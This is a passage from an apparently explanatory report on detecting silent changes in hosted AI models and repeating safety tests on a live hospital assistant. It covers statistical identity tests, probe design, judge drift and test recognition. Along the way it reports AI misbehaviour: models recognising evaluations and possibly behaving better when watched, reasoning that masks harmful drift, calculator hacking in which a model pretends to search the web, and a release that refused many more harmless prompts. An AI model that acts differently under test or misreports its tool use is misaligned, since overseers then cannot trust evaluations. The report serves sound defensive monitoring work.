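Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this check into a formal test. Let $P$ be the distribution of answers from a reference system and $Q$ the distribution from the system under test. The null hypothesis, which the test can reject, is that $P = Q$. The reference can be a trusted copy of the model or, if the model's weights are secret, the same API at an earlier date.

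The test measures the distance between the two sets of answers with a statistic known as the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. In simplified notation,

$$\text{MMD} = \bar{k}(P,P) + \bar{k}(Q,Q) - 2\,\bar{k}(P,Q)$$

where $\bar{k}(P,Q)$ is the average similarity between an answer from $P$ and an answer from $Q$ to the same prompt. The researchers measured similarity by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token. If each word were one token, "Take two tablets daily" and "Take one tablet daily" would match in two positions out of four.

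Suppose answers are 50 tokens long. The March answers match one another in 30 positions on average, and so do the October answers. If March answers also match October answers in 30 positions on average, the distance is $30 + 30 - 60 = 0$. If they match in only 24, the distance is $30 + 30 - 48 = 12$, and the tester has to work out whether chance alone could produce a distance that large.

Gao and colleagues tried the test on five open models that they had altered by quantization or by watermarking, which hides a statistical pattern in the text. They had the models continue passages from Wikipedia, using 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt. The test detected the typical alteration 77.4% of the time, but it was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit precision. It also detected fine-tuning on computer code more than half the time after one pass through the data, even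 though the prompts were unrelated to code.

In the summer of 2024, the researchers applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models, comparing their answers with those from Meta's published weights. The test flagged 11 endpoints, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Every Perplexity endpoint failed, and Perplexity's version of one model differed from Meta's about as much as a different company's model did. Together AI passed every test. The paper discloses that Percy Liang co-founded Together AI and states that the company did not see the results before publication.

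The size of a difference is a poor guide to its importance. For coding questions, where the researchers could score the answers automatically, the distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in their accuracy gap. Some pairs were far apart but about equally accurate, often because both were wrong in different ways.

### Log probability tracking

Testing whole answers every hour gets expensive. Chauvin and colleagues found that testing one token can be enough if the API also returns log probabilities, the natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to its most likely next tokens. For example, a token with a probability of 60% has a log probability of about −0.51.

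These log probabilities contain much more information than the text does. If the probability of opening with "The" falls from 60% to 55%, a reader would need hundreds of answers to notice, but the log probability shows the shift directly. The choice of prompt hardly matters, because fine-tuning and quantization usually alter weights throughout the model. The researchers used the single letter "x" because the longest prompt they tested improved detection by only about one percentage point.

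Log probabilities still fluctuate a little between identical requests, for the same reasons that answers vary at temperature 0. The method therefore sends "x" several times on each occasion and compares averages. For each token $i$, let $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ be its average log probability in the first sample and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ its average in the second. With $n$ tokens in all, the test statistic is the average absolute difference:

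$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

APIs return log probabilities for only the top few tokens, between 5 and 20 in this study. If a token is missing from one response, the method assigns it the lowest log probability in that response, since its true value cannot be higher.

#### A worked example

Suppose the hospital sends "x" four times on Monday and four times on Tuesday, and tracks two tokens.

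| | "The" | "It" |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | −0.50, −0.52, −0.49, −0.51 | −1.20, −1.17, −1.22, −1.19 |
| Monday's average | −0.505 | −1.195 |
| Tuesday | −0.60, −0.58, −0.61, −0.59 | −1.04, −1.07, −1.02, −1.05 |
| Tuesday's average | −0.595 | −1.045 |
| Absolute difference | 0.09 | 0.15 |

The statistic is $S = (0.09 + 0.15)/2 = 0.12$. The hospital uses a permutation test to check whether chance could explain this value. If nothing changed between the two days, the labels "Monday" and "Tuesday" are arbitrary, and shuffling them should often give an $S$ about as large.

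Swapping the first Monday response with the first Tuesday response, for example, reduces $S$ to 0.055. There are 70 ways to divide eight responses into two groups of four. Only two give an $S$ of at least 0.12, the real division and the same division with the names of the days exchanged. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this large if nothing changed, is $2/70$, or about 3%. At the usual 5% threshold, the hospital would conclude that the model had changed.

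Sample size limits what the test can show. With three responses a day there are 20 divisions, so the p-value can never be lower than $2/20$, or 10%, however large the change is. With ten responses a day there are 184,756, so a program normally tries a random selection of them.

#### Accuracy and cost

To measure accuracy, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark that produces 58 slightly altered versions of a model by fine-tuning it, deleting some of its weights or adding random noise to the weights. They applied it to five open models of up to 8 billion parameters and compared log probability tracking with two other methods, model equality testing and a set of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions.

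| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

AUC is the chance that a test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The costs are based on the price of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The margins of error for the first two methods overlap considerably, so the clear advantage of log probabilities over the algebra questions is their lower cost. But log probability tracking was far more sensitive than either of the other methods to several kinds of small change, and could reliably detect fine-tuning on a single conversation.

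LoRA fine-tuning was hard for every method to detect. In one model, a single step of LoRA moved the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning. This difficulty matters because Guo and colleagues found that LoRA training on harmless examples can weaken refusals. Neither experiment measured detection and safety together, so it is unknown whether one update could weaken refusals and still go undetected.

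#### Tracking 189 endpoints

The low price allowed Chauvin and colleagues to monitor 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. Hourly tests at the 5% threshold would produce over 400 false alarms a year on each endpoint, so they used a much stricter rule. They compared each set of 24 hourly responses with the next and reported a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The change in the worked example, with an $S$ of 0.12, would have been far too small to report under this rule.

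Under this rule they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year of monitoring. The rate differed widely between providers. Fireworks had nine on 14 endpoints, while OpenAI had none on 19. All but three of the changes affected open models, whose weights anyone can download. Each host decides how to run these models, so they may be less stable than customers expect.

The researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. Fireworks and xAI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. At another host, Chutes, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which probably reflects a superficial change in how the software turns tokens into text.

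The rule suits a survey better than a hospital. Comparing each day with the next can miss a series of small changes, as with practical drift, so the hospital should compare each new sample with one from 1 March. It has to collect that reference sample at certification, because if it starts in June, it can't detect a change the supplier made in April.

### Border input tracking

Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter returned log probabilities. For the others, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces border input tracking (B3IT), a method that needs only the text of the answer.

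It depends on finding prompts for which two possible first tokens have almost exactly the same score. If the scores of two tokens differ by $d$, the probability of the higher-scoring one at temperature $T$ is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/T}}$$

When the two tokens' scores are equal, each token has a 50% chance at any temperature. Suppose a tiny change to the model raises one score by 0.01. At temperature 1, that token's probability rises to 50.2%, which would take tens of thousands of answers to detect. At temperature 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, so a prompt that used to get both answers now nearly always gets the same one.

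With an ordinary prompt, lowering the temperature weakens the signal instead. At temperature 0.001, the model almost always picks the leading token, whether its lead is 2 points or 2.01. The researchers proved that, as the temperature approaches zero, the strength of the signal falls to zero for prompts with a single leading token, while for prompts with a tie it grows without limit for almost any small change in the weights.

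Exact ties are common in practice because computers round the scores and the scores fluctuate slightly with server load. In theory, ties should be almost impossible, since scores can take any value. The tester can find them by sending many one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeping those that get more than one answer. For most of the commercial models in the study, this took fewer than 1,500 requests.

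In the version the researchers chose, the tester selects five of these border inputs and collects 50 reference answers to each. Each later check sends every input three times. A single input would be unreliable, because an unchanged model that is perfectly tied between two answers will give three identical answers a quarter of the time. The chance of this happening on all five inputs is $(1/4)^5$, or about one in a thousand.

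On nine open models of up to 9 billion parameters, this version reached an AUC of 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best competing text-only method reached 0.61 for the same money and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. Log probability tracking was still somewhat more accurate, so it is the better choice for customers who can get log probabilities.

Chauvin and colleagues looked for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers. They found at least one on 73% of the endpoints after trying 1,000 prompts and on 76% after 2,000. The share rose to 78% when they included endpoints where they first had to pay for some reasoning tokens. Border inputs for one model were almost useless for another, so customers have to search again after changing models.

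The researchers had earlier monitored a separate set of 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the answers stayed close to the reference for at least four days and then stayed away from it for at least four. Eight endpoints met this condition, and Together AI's changelog confirmed one of them. On 29 January the company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many parameters. A customer who had missed the notice would have been relying on a safety test of a model that the endpoint no longer served.

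### Tests that need a copy of the model

If the hospital's assistant runs on an open model, the hospital can run its own copy as a reference. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares the two by taking one answer from the API for each prompt and ranking it among many answers from the reference copy, according to how predictable its words are to that copy. If the two models are the same, the API's answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. If the ranks bunch together over many prompts, the models differ. The prompts can be ordinary user messages.

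A simple comparison with a trusted copy can mistake a host's legitimate settings, such as a different temperature or its own default system prompt, for a substituted model. Hosts often don't document these settings. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses the case where a provider sends a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. It scores how unlikely each answer is under the claimed model. A different temperature makes the whole batch a little more or less likely, while a substitute model produces a few answers that are very unlikely. The method adjusts for the overall shift and then counts the very unlikely answers.

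*API-TAIL* had a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9% on 26 endpoints that appeared to be serving the advertised model. In 13 of 16 settings, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting a substitute that answered 10% of 200 requests. Adapted versions of the rank-based test and model equality testing, given the same allowance for legitimate differences, detected nothing in the main short-answer comparisons. In one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, *API-TAIL* detected no substitution at the 10% rate even with 400 requests.

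### What a detected change leaves open

Public records have directly confirmed only one of the 45 changes that the log probability and border input studies flagged on commercial endpoints. There is no ground truth for most of the others. Some may be new hardware or software that makes no difference a patient would notice, and a few may be false alarms. The accuracy figures come from small open models with known alterations, so they do not measure how often an alarm on a large commercial model is right.

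An alarm also does not identify the cause. Anthropic tells customers that an unexpected difference, when the model name has not changed, most likely comes from an update to its serving infrastructure. That infrastructure includes the safety classifiers, so the hospital could not dismiss the difference as harmless.

The tests a customer can run depend on the access the provider gives. The border input method works best at temperature 0, which customers of GPT-6 Astra cannot set. Models that reason before they answer are harder to test if the provider hides the reasoning, because the first token the customer sees is not the first one the model wrote. Providers can also change their rules. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. This made one-token checks impossible on OpenRouter. A provider could also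 recognise monitoring queries and treat them differently from ordinary traffic.

Some changes do not affect the first token. For example, a provider could make a model more likely to stop early at busy times, which would shorten its answers without changing how they begin. Chauvin and colleagues consider such changes rare because most realistic changes to a model alter its weights and so should show up in the first token. Their argument does not cover changes to the layers around the model.

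The hospital's findings depend heavily on those layers. If the supplier ran the input filter that finding D depends on and then switched it off, the letter "x" would still reach the same model and get the same log probabilities, so every test of the first token would show no change. These tests would also miss a routing rule that sends only certain topics to a weaker model. Identity tests can also raise false alarms. They would very probably flag Kaya's 4-bit copy of Qwen3-4B, even though its safety results showed no significant change.

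## Repeating the safety tests on the live system

Identity tests can show that the hospital's assistant has changed, but not whether it still refuses harmful requests. The most direct way to find out is to run the safety tests again. The hospital keeps a fixed set of probes, which are test prompts whose wording never changes. It sends them to the production system on a schedule and compares each new answer with the March answer to the same probe.

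### Comparing the answers in pairs

Suppose that in October the assistant refuses 376 of finding A's 400 requests, down from 388, a fall of three percentage points. Suppose also that 16 requests went from refusal to compliance, 4 went from compliance to refusal, and 380 got the same verdict both times. If nothing had changed, each of the 20 switches would have been equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 would occur only about 1% of the time.

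The standard error of a measured change is roughly how far the estimate tends to stray from the true value by chance. For $n$ probes, of which $b$ switched to compliance and $c$ switched to refusal,

$$\text{drift} = \frac{c-b}{n}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The October drift is −3.0 points, with a standard error of 1.1 points. If the hospital compared only the totals instead of pairing the results by request, the standard error would be about 1.5 points, because it would include the variation in difficulty between requests.

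Pairing works only if the measurement stays the same. The tester should fix the wording of the probes, the number of answers to each, the limit on answer length, the scorer and the scorer's instructions. The assistant's settings need more thought because they are part of what the hospital wants to test. For example, the IT department lowered the reasoning level in August, so the hospital should run the probes at both the old and new levels. A fall in scores only at the new level would suggest that the department's change was responsible, while a fall at both would suggest another cause.

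The probes also have to reach the model the same way patients' messages do. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) describes a model that refused to give a pseudo-scientific statement a reliability score in all 15 runs through its web interface. Through the API, the same version scored the statement 25 every time. If a hospital sent its probes straight to the supplier's API, without its own system prompt and filters, it could be testing a different system from the one its patients use.

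### Requests near the line

The assistant probably refuses most of finding A's requests every time, which makes those requests poor at detecting drift. Suppose the model chooses between two tokens, one for refusing and one for complying, at temperature 1, and the refusal token's score is higher by $d$. The model refuses half of the time when $d$ is 0 and 99% of the time when $d$ is 4.6. An update that lowers $d$ by 0.5 in both cases cuts the first refusal rate from 50% to 38%, but the second only from 99% to 98.4%. With 100 answers to each request, the first fall is about 2.4 standard errors and the second about 0.6. Chauvin and colleagues looked for tied tokens in their identity test for the same reason.

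*RefusalBench* (2026), a test of refusals on biological research questions, put the same 141 prompts to three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, five times each. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 were practically indistinguishable. Version 4.7 refused 23 more prompts in most runs, and no prompt moved the other way. The refusal rate on harmless prompts rose from 32.9% to 76.6%. The rate was already 100% on dual-use prompts, which could help with legitimate or harmful work, so a monitor with only those prompts would have missed a large change in policy.

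The hospital can find its own borderline requests by sending each candidate 20 times in March and keeping those that get mixed verdicts. It should then test the chosen requests again and use the new results as the baseline. Some will have received mixed verdicts only by chance, and if the first results were the baseline, their return to normal would look like drift. The set should include harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, since Opus's behavior changed on those.

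These probes supplement the original 400. A fall from 50% to 40% on borderline requests is an early warning, but it doesn't show whether the 97% in the certificate still holds.

Repeated tests should also report how often the model refuses, separately from its harm ratings. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared eight model releases in two phases and rated how harmful their responses were. The newer GPT and Claude models refused less often than their predecessors. Because refusals received the lowest harm rating, a model's average harm rating could rise when it refused less, even if its other answers were no more harmful.

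### How small a change a repeated test can detect

A safety test that finds no drift is reassuring only if it could have detected drift. Kaplan measured whether tests could do this by deliberately creating drift of known strength. The experiment used two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase. Kaplan fine-tuned copies of each on 6,000 medical questions. One copy of each model learned only from correct answers, and the others learned from progressively larger shares of subtly harmful answers, up to 100%. Copies of the same model saw the same questions and received the same amount of training, so they differed only in the share of harmful answers.

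The main probes were not about medicine. They tested whether the fine-tuning had changed the model more broadly:

- Self-interest: 30 questions on whether the model turns down resources or access that its task does not need.
- Oversight: 30 questions on whether it accepts being stopped or modified.
- Harmful requests: 35 requests from HarmBench, a public safety benchmark.

With help from another model, Kaplan wrote six paraphrases of each self-interest or oversight question, or "stem", which gave 180 probes per topic. Paraphrases of one stem tend to get the same verdict, so they are not independent evidence. In one comparison, this made the variance three times what it would be if every reply were independent. Kaplan therefore calculated the uncertainty by resampling whole stems.

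Every copy answered every probe twice, so the differences between its two sets of answers showed how much scores vary by chance. Across 40 combinations of model and setting, the two self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 points, though the average was 0.6 points because positive and negative differences partly cancelled. The 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, about as many as expected by chance. Without this test, a hospital might have investigated many of the 3-point differences as possible drift.

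The minimum detectable drift is the smallest true change that a test would detect 80% of the time. It equals 2.8 standard errors. An estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level. If the true change were exactly that large, the estimate would fall short half of the time, so another 0.84 standard errors are needed to raise the chance of detection to 80%. Finding A has a standard error of at most about 1.2 points when nothing has changed, so its test of 400 requests can reliably detect a fall of about 3.4 points. Halving the minimum detectable drift would take four times as many requests. For a hospital that wanted a 90% chance of detection, the minimum detectable drift would be 1.16 times as large.

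In Kaplan's experiment the figure depended heavily on the topic and the model:

| Minimum detectable drift, in points | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 2.5 to 3.2 | 5.2 to 5.7 | 11.1 to 14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 6.5 to 8.0 | 8.6 to 8.7 | 21.7 to 23.3 |
| Llama | 8.3 to 10.8 | 7.6 to 11.3 | 19.6 to 20.5 |

With reasoning on, Qwen gave the desired self-interest answer about 95% of the time, and answers this consistent add little noise. The case for near-the-line requests still holds, because although the test can detect smaller percentage-point changes near 95%, the same underlying change in the model also moves the result by fewer points.

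The column closest to an ordinary safety certificate is the weakest. With only 35 harmful requests and no paraphrases, the test would probably miss a ten-point fall in a model's refusal rate. Rare failures are even harder to detect. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a failure rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each version. With finding B's 1,000 medication answers, a test would usually miss a doubling of dose errors from 8 to 16.

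A better scorer would barely have improved precision. When the AI classifier scored 600 replies a second time, it gave 98.5% of them the same label. Inconsistent scoring accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability in the self-interest comparisons, and the models' own randomness accounted for most of the rest. A hospital with money to spend on precision would do better to spend it on writing more questions.

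The repeat test should also compare each finding separately. In a preliminary run on seven topics, training on harmful advice moved Qwen's overall score by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but self-interest worsened by about 18 points.

### Drift that reasoning hides

With reasoning on, the harmful training appeared to have little effect on Qwen until nearly all of the advice in the training data was bad. With reasoning off, the same weights gave very different results. The table compares each copy with the one trained only on correct answers, and shows how often each copy gave harmful advice on 240 medical questions that were not in its training data.

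| Share of harmful training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest drift, reasoning on (points) | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Self-interest drift, reasoning off (points) | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Harmful medical advice, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful medical advice, reasoning off | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

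At 75%, the drift with reasoning on was within about 3 points of zero, too small to distinguish from no drift. With reasoning off, it was 30 points. Llama, which cannot reason before answering, drifted by 19 points on the same data.

Very little reasoning was enough to hide the change. In a separate run at 75%, the drift was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points after 256 tokens, although Kaplan's software usually cut the reasoning off before the model had finished. Meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, also seemed to hide some of the drift, but that result is less certain. Fewer than 2% of replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer, so the model was not reasoning its way to a bad position and then covering it up. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how the model answers directly. Another possible explanation is that reasoning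 restores some of the effect of the original safety training.

Tests with reasoning on therefore certify the model only for that setting. If the hospital's testers had used a high reasoning level in March, then when the IT department cut reasoning in August to save money, it could have exposed behaviour that was already in the weights when the certificate was issued. Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning both on and off. Some suppliers may not let customers turn it off, and testing at the lowest available level could miss most of the drift if a few hundred tokens of reasoning are enough to hide it. Drift that appears only with reasoning off is less dangerous to customers who cannot turn it off, although Kaplan notes that an input that cuts the reasoning short could have the same effect.

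Training on correct data also carried a risk. With reasoning off, the copy of Qwen trained only on correct medical answers had a refusal rate for harmful requests 31 points lower than the original model's. With reasoning on, it was 9 points lower, which is within the noise. Kaplan had not planned this comparison, but the result agrees with what Qi and colleagues found for ordinary fine-tuning.

Kaplan caused the drift deliberately, so the experiment does not show how often a supplier's update has this effect. Both models are also small, and reasoning may not hide drift equally well in a large commercial model. Most of the points on the curve come from a single training run. Readings of an unchanged model also varied by up to about 3 points between rented servers, which matters to a customer who cannot choose the server.

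Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests checking whether a test catches misbehaviour that has been planted deliberately. A hospital could do this by deleting the safety instructions from a copy of its system prompt and running the probes on that copy. If the results barely changed, either the instructions had little effect or the probes could not detect their removal, and it would be worth finding out which.

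### Readings from inside the model

Someone with access to the weights can also look for drift in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Kaplan used published code that compares responses showing a trait, such as power-seeking, with responses that do not, and finds the direction in the activations that separates them. Kaplan then measured how far fine-tuning had moved a model's activations along that direction, averaged over 115 prompts.

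On Qwen, the internal power-seeking reading rose steadily with the share of harmful advice. At 25% harmful advice, it had shifted 20% as far as it did at 100%, and at 75% it had shifted 71% as far. Self-interest drift with reasoning off had also reached 71% of its maximum at 75% harmful advice, but the ordinary test, with reasoning on, showed no drift.

But the reading also moved after harmless training. Training on correct medical advice alone caused about twice as large a shift as the harmful content added later, although the model's answers on self-interest had not become worse. An alarm triggered by any movement in the reading would go off after almost any fine-tuning. To show that a change is harmful, the operator needs to compare the model with a matched copy trained on harmless data. Even two training runs on identical data, with different random seeds, differed by up to about 20%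 of the full shift on some traits.

The hospital cannot take such readings without its supplier's weights, but according to Kaplan, testing with reasoning off recovers much of the same information.

### When the scorer changes

A scorer's bias cancels out of the comparison only while the scorer stays the same. The hospital can keep a copy of the weights if its AI judge is an open model, but the supplier of a hosted model can change or retire it, and a newer version may not be a safe replacement.

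Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested the effect of replacing three judge models with newer versions, using a fixed set of machine-learning research proposals. The newer Qwen judge was more lenient than the old one by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer Gemma judge was stricter on a small set of constructed examples, but the difference nearly disappeared on the larger pool. The newer Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score but still wrote specific comments on each one, so a person who read a few of its reports would have seen nothing wrong.

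If the new judge is uniformly stricter, the tester can convert the old scores to the new scale. If it ranks the answers in a different order, no conversion will work, and the tester has to score the old answers again. If it gives nearly everything the same score, the tester should not use it. This last failure is especially dangerous in a monitor, because if the judge labelled every reply a refusal, the results would look perfectly stable even if the system had changed.

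Zhang and Yang found that about 200 test calls can be enough to distinguish these cases before the new judge scores anything important. The calls have to use the hospital's own kind of material, because the Mistral judge that failed on research proposals could still tell good from bad in code reviews.

A judge can also change without warning during monitoring. To detect this, Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, adds a set of anchors, which are fixed answers that people have already labelled, and has the current judge rescore some of them at regular intervals. A change in the assistant cannot affect these old answers, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels changes, the judge must have changed. Li's statistical method also accounts for continual checking of the results.

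Li tested this with two real changes to the judge. After a switch from one Gemini model to another, the method identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. After the judge received stricter instructions, which made the product seem to get worse, the method identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs. The judge has to score the anchors often enough for a change in its scoring to be detected before it sets off a false alarm about the product. When the alarms for the judge and the product come close together, the method always attributes them to the judge, so a real fault in the product that began at the same time would need a separate investigation.

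The hospital could use a hundred of the March answers, labeled by its own clinicians, as anchors. It should also keep the rest of the March answers. If the judge changes in July, the hospital can have the new version score the March and October answers on the same day, which makes the comparison fair again.

Whether a test finds an effect can depend on how the responses are scored. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested how different descriptions of a situation affect compliance with harmful requests. A keyword search for refusals found one significant effect among 140, while an AI judge found 21 in the same experiment.

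### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, repeated tests will show how it behaves when tested, and it may behave worse with patients.

Current models can distinguish tests from real use to a considerable degree. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. The models' AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors. The researchers treat these figures as an upper limit on what a model would notice without being asked. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found something like this distinction inside models too, as activations differed between test prompts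 and deployment prompts in all six models it studied.

The problem has already disrupted professional assessments. Anthropic said it withheld the full results of one test suite for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the suite consisted of many variants of three extreme scenarios and the model's responses often mentioned being tested (quoted in Willison, 2025). In February 2026 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. According to the system card, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo had found no egregious misalignment, but the model's responses mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much without substantial further experiments.

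It is less clear how much recognition changes behaviour. Nayan and colleagues sent 200 harmful prompts to 35 open models, which complied with 18.0% of them on average. When the prompt added that a grader would assess the response, compliance fell to 13.2%, which fits the worry that models behave better when tested. But it fell even further, to 12.2%, when the prompt stressed that the situation was real. Only one of 15 correlations between measures of awareness and its effects was significant. Models that were better at recognising tests tended to be worse at resisting the influence of framing (a strong correlation of −0.79). The researchers conclude that no single awareness score is a reliable guide to safety in use.

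Other results also suggest that a model can recognize a test and still misbehave. OpenAI reports that during part of o3's training, before any safety training, the share of alignment tests in which the model reasoned about being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. In many of these tests, it misbehaved about as often as before. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), 11 of 15 models treated the task as a test in fewer than 5% of their reasoning traces under every condition. Such counts include only what a model writes, so they can miss cases where it recognizes a test without mentioning it.

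Two AI judges gave Kaplan's probes an average rating of 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like tests. Yet the model's answers to the most test-like self-interest questions drifted as much as its answers to the others. In one condition, the model mentioned on 75% of the probes that it was being tested, and it showed no drift. These results are somewhat reassuring about accidental drift, but the experiment did not include a model that hides drift on purpose.

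A comparison over time is less distorted by test recognition than a single test, provided the assistant recognises the probes equally well in March and October and responds to recognition in the same way. The distortion then affects both results and largely cancels. However, a new version that is better at recognising tests could score higher in October while treating patients worse. This is a realistic case, since Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 remarks on being tested significantly more often than earlier models did.

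One response is to make the tests more realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built a simulated AI laboratory where models worked as research assistants. The models could not reliably distinguish transcripts from the simulation from real deployment data.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested a new model on real ChatGPT conversations from users who had allowed this use. They removed identifying details and deleted everything after one of the user's messages, and the new model wrote the next reply. It showed signs of recognising a test about as rarely as in real traffic. In 13 cases where the frequency of a type of forbidden content had changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts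 did so in 7.

The simulation also greatly underestimated a form of cheating called calculator hacking. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns in GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2. Most of the largest errors seem to have come from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, especially in the tools. This is a serious limitation for the hospital, whose assistant depends on an alert tool and a drug reference. Anyone reusing real patients' messages also needs permission and must first remove personal details carefully.

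Evaluators could also look inside the model. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues for this because models' ability to recognise tests increasingly affects evaluations that observe only behaviour. Suppliers would have to give outside evaluators much more access than the hospital has.

### Probes that become known

A fixed set of probes also loses value when somebody uses it to improve the system. Suppose the hospital's IT department looks up the 12 requests that the assistant failed to refuse in March and adds a sentence about each to the system prompt. The assistant might then refuse all 400 probes, while its answers to every other harmful request stayed the same. This can also happen unintentionally, because a supplier that keeps logs of its customers' requests has a copy of every probe, and a probe from a public benchmark such as HarmBench can end up in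 any developer's training data.

OpenAI built new tests from incidents with a model that worked on long tasks, and found that improving the model on those tests made it safer in production. But once developers have trained against a test, its score is weaker evidence of how the model behaves in other situations. OpenAI also warns that developers who keep turning the failures they catch into tests and training against them may favour models that misbehave only where nobody is checking.

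The usual remedy is to keep the probes private and replace them regularly. Rewording them may not be enough, since Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised many variants of the same three scenarios. But if the hospital asks new questions, it has no March answers to compare the results with.

The hospital can solve this by preparing replacement requests in advance. At certification, the testers could write 2,400 harmful requests instead of 400, run them all, and store the answers. Each month, the hospital would then use a fresh batch of 300 and repeat the same 100. Each batch would have a baseline from March, and nobody at the hospital could tune the assistant to requests they had not yet seen. The supplier would still have received all the requests in March, so the hospital would need a contract that forbids training on its messages.

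The 100 repeated questions would serve as a check on the test set itself. If the two groups had scored alike in March, but in October the assistant still refused 97% of the repeated questions and only 90% of the new ones, the most likely explanation would be that somebody had tuned the system to the repeated ones.

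## Signals from real use

Probes can only detect changes in a model's answers to questions that testers thought to ask. Ordinary traffic also includes new topics, long conversations, broken tools and kinds of patient the testers never considered. It also shows how often a failure happens in practice, which can differ from what results on difficult test prompts suggest. Williams and colleagues report both rates for hateful content from OpenAI's models. GPT-5.1 gave unsafe answers to 15.9% of difficult prompts, compared with 5.7% for GPT-5.4. In real ChatGPT conversations, the two models had nearly the same rate, at 38 and 39 hateful replies per 100,000.

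Traffic can also expose failures that nobody has written a test for. Few test writers would have thought to look for calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. The model does arithmetic with its browser tool while behaving as if it had searched the web.

The drawback of signals from real use is that nobody controls the questions. Patients ask about different things from week to week, most questions have no known correct answer for comparison, and a metric can change for reasons unrelated to the model.

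### What to count

The hospital could compute all of these signals from its own logs and records:

| Signal | How to compute it | Drift that moves it | What else moves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals by type of request | Refusals divided by messages, for each topic | A more cautious model or system prompt | One patient retrying the same message |
| Filter triggers | Blocked messages per 1,000 | A looser filter, or a new wave of attacks | A news story about overdoses |
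| Scored random sample | Share of sampled answers with an error | An update that causes more dose errors | A change in the scorer |
| Tool calls and permission denials | Failed or denied calls divided by all calls | A renamed alert function, or a model that tries to open records it doesn't need | A network fault |
| Hand-offs to nurses | Conversations passed on divided by all conversations | A model that misses emergencies | A flu outbreak |
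| Corrections, complaints and incident reports | Reports per 1,000 conversations | Worse answers | An easier complaint form |
| Language, topic and age of users | Share of messages from each group | New kinds of patient | A new version of the topic classifier |

A fall in a signal can be as worrying as a rise. Filter triggers, for example, drop when attackers lose interest, but also when someone switches the filter off or a new jailbreak gets past it. The hospital also has to read some signals together, such as failed calls and the hand-off rate. If the IT department renames the alert function, the log will show a failed call at the next emergency. But if an update makes the model stop calling the nurse at all, no calls will fail, and the only sign will be a lower hand-off rate.

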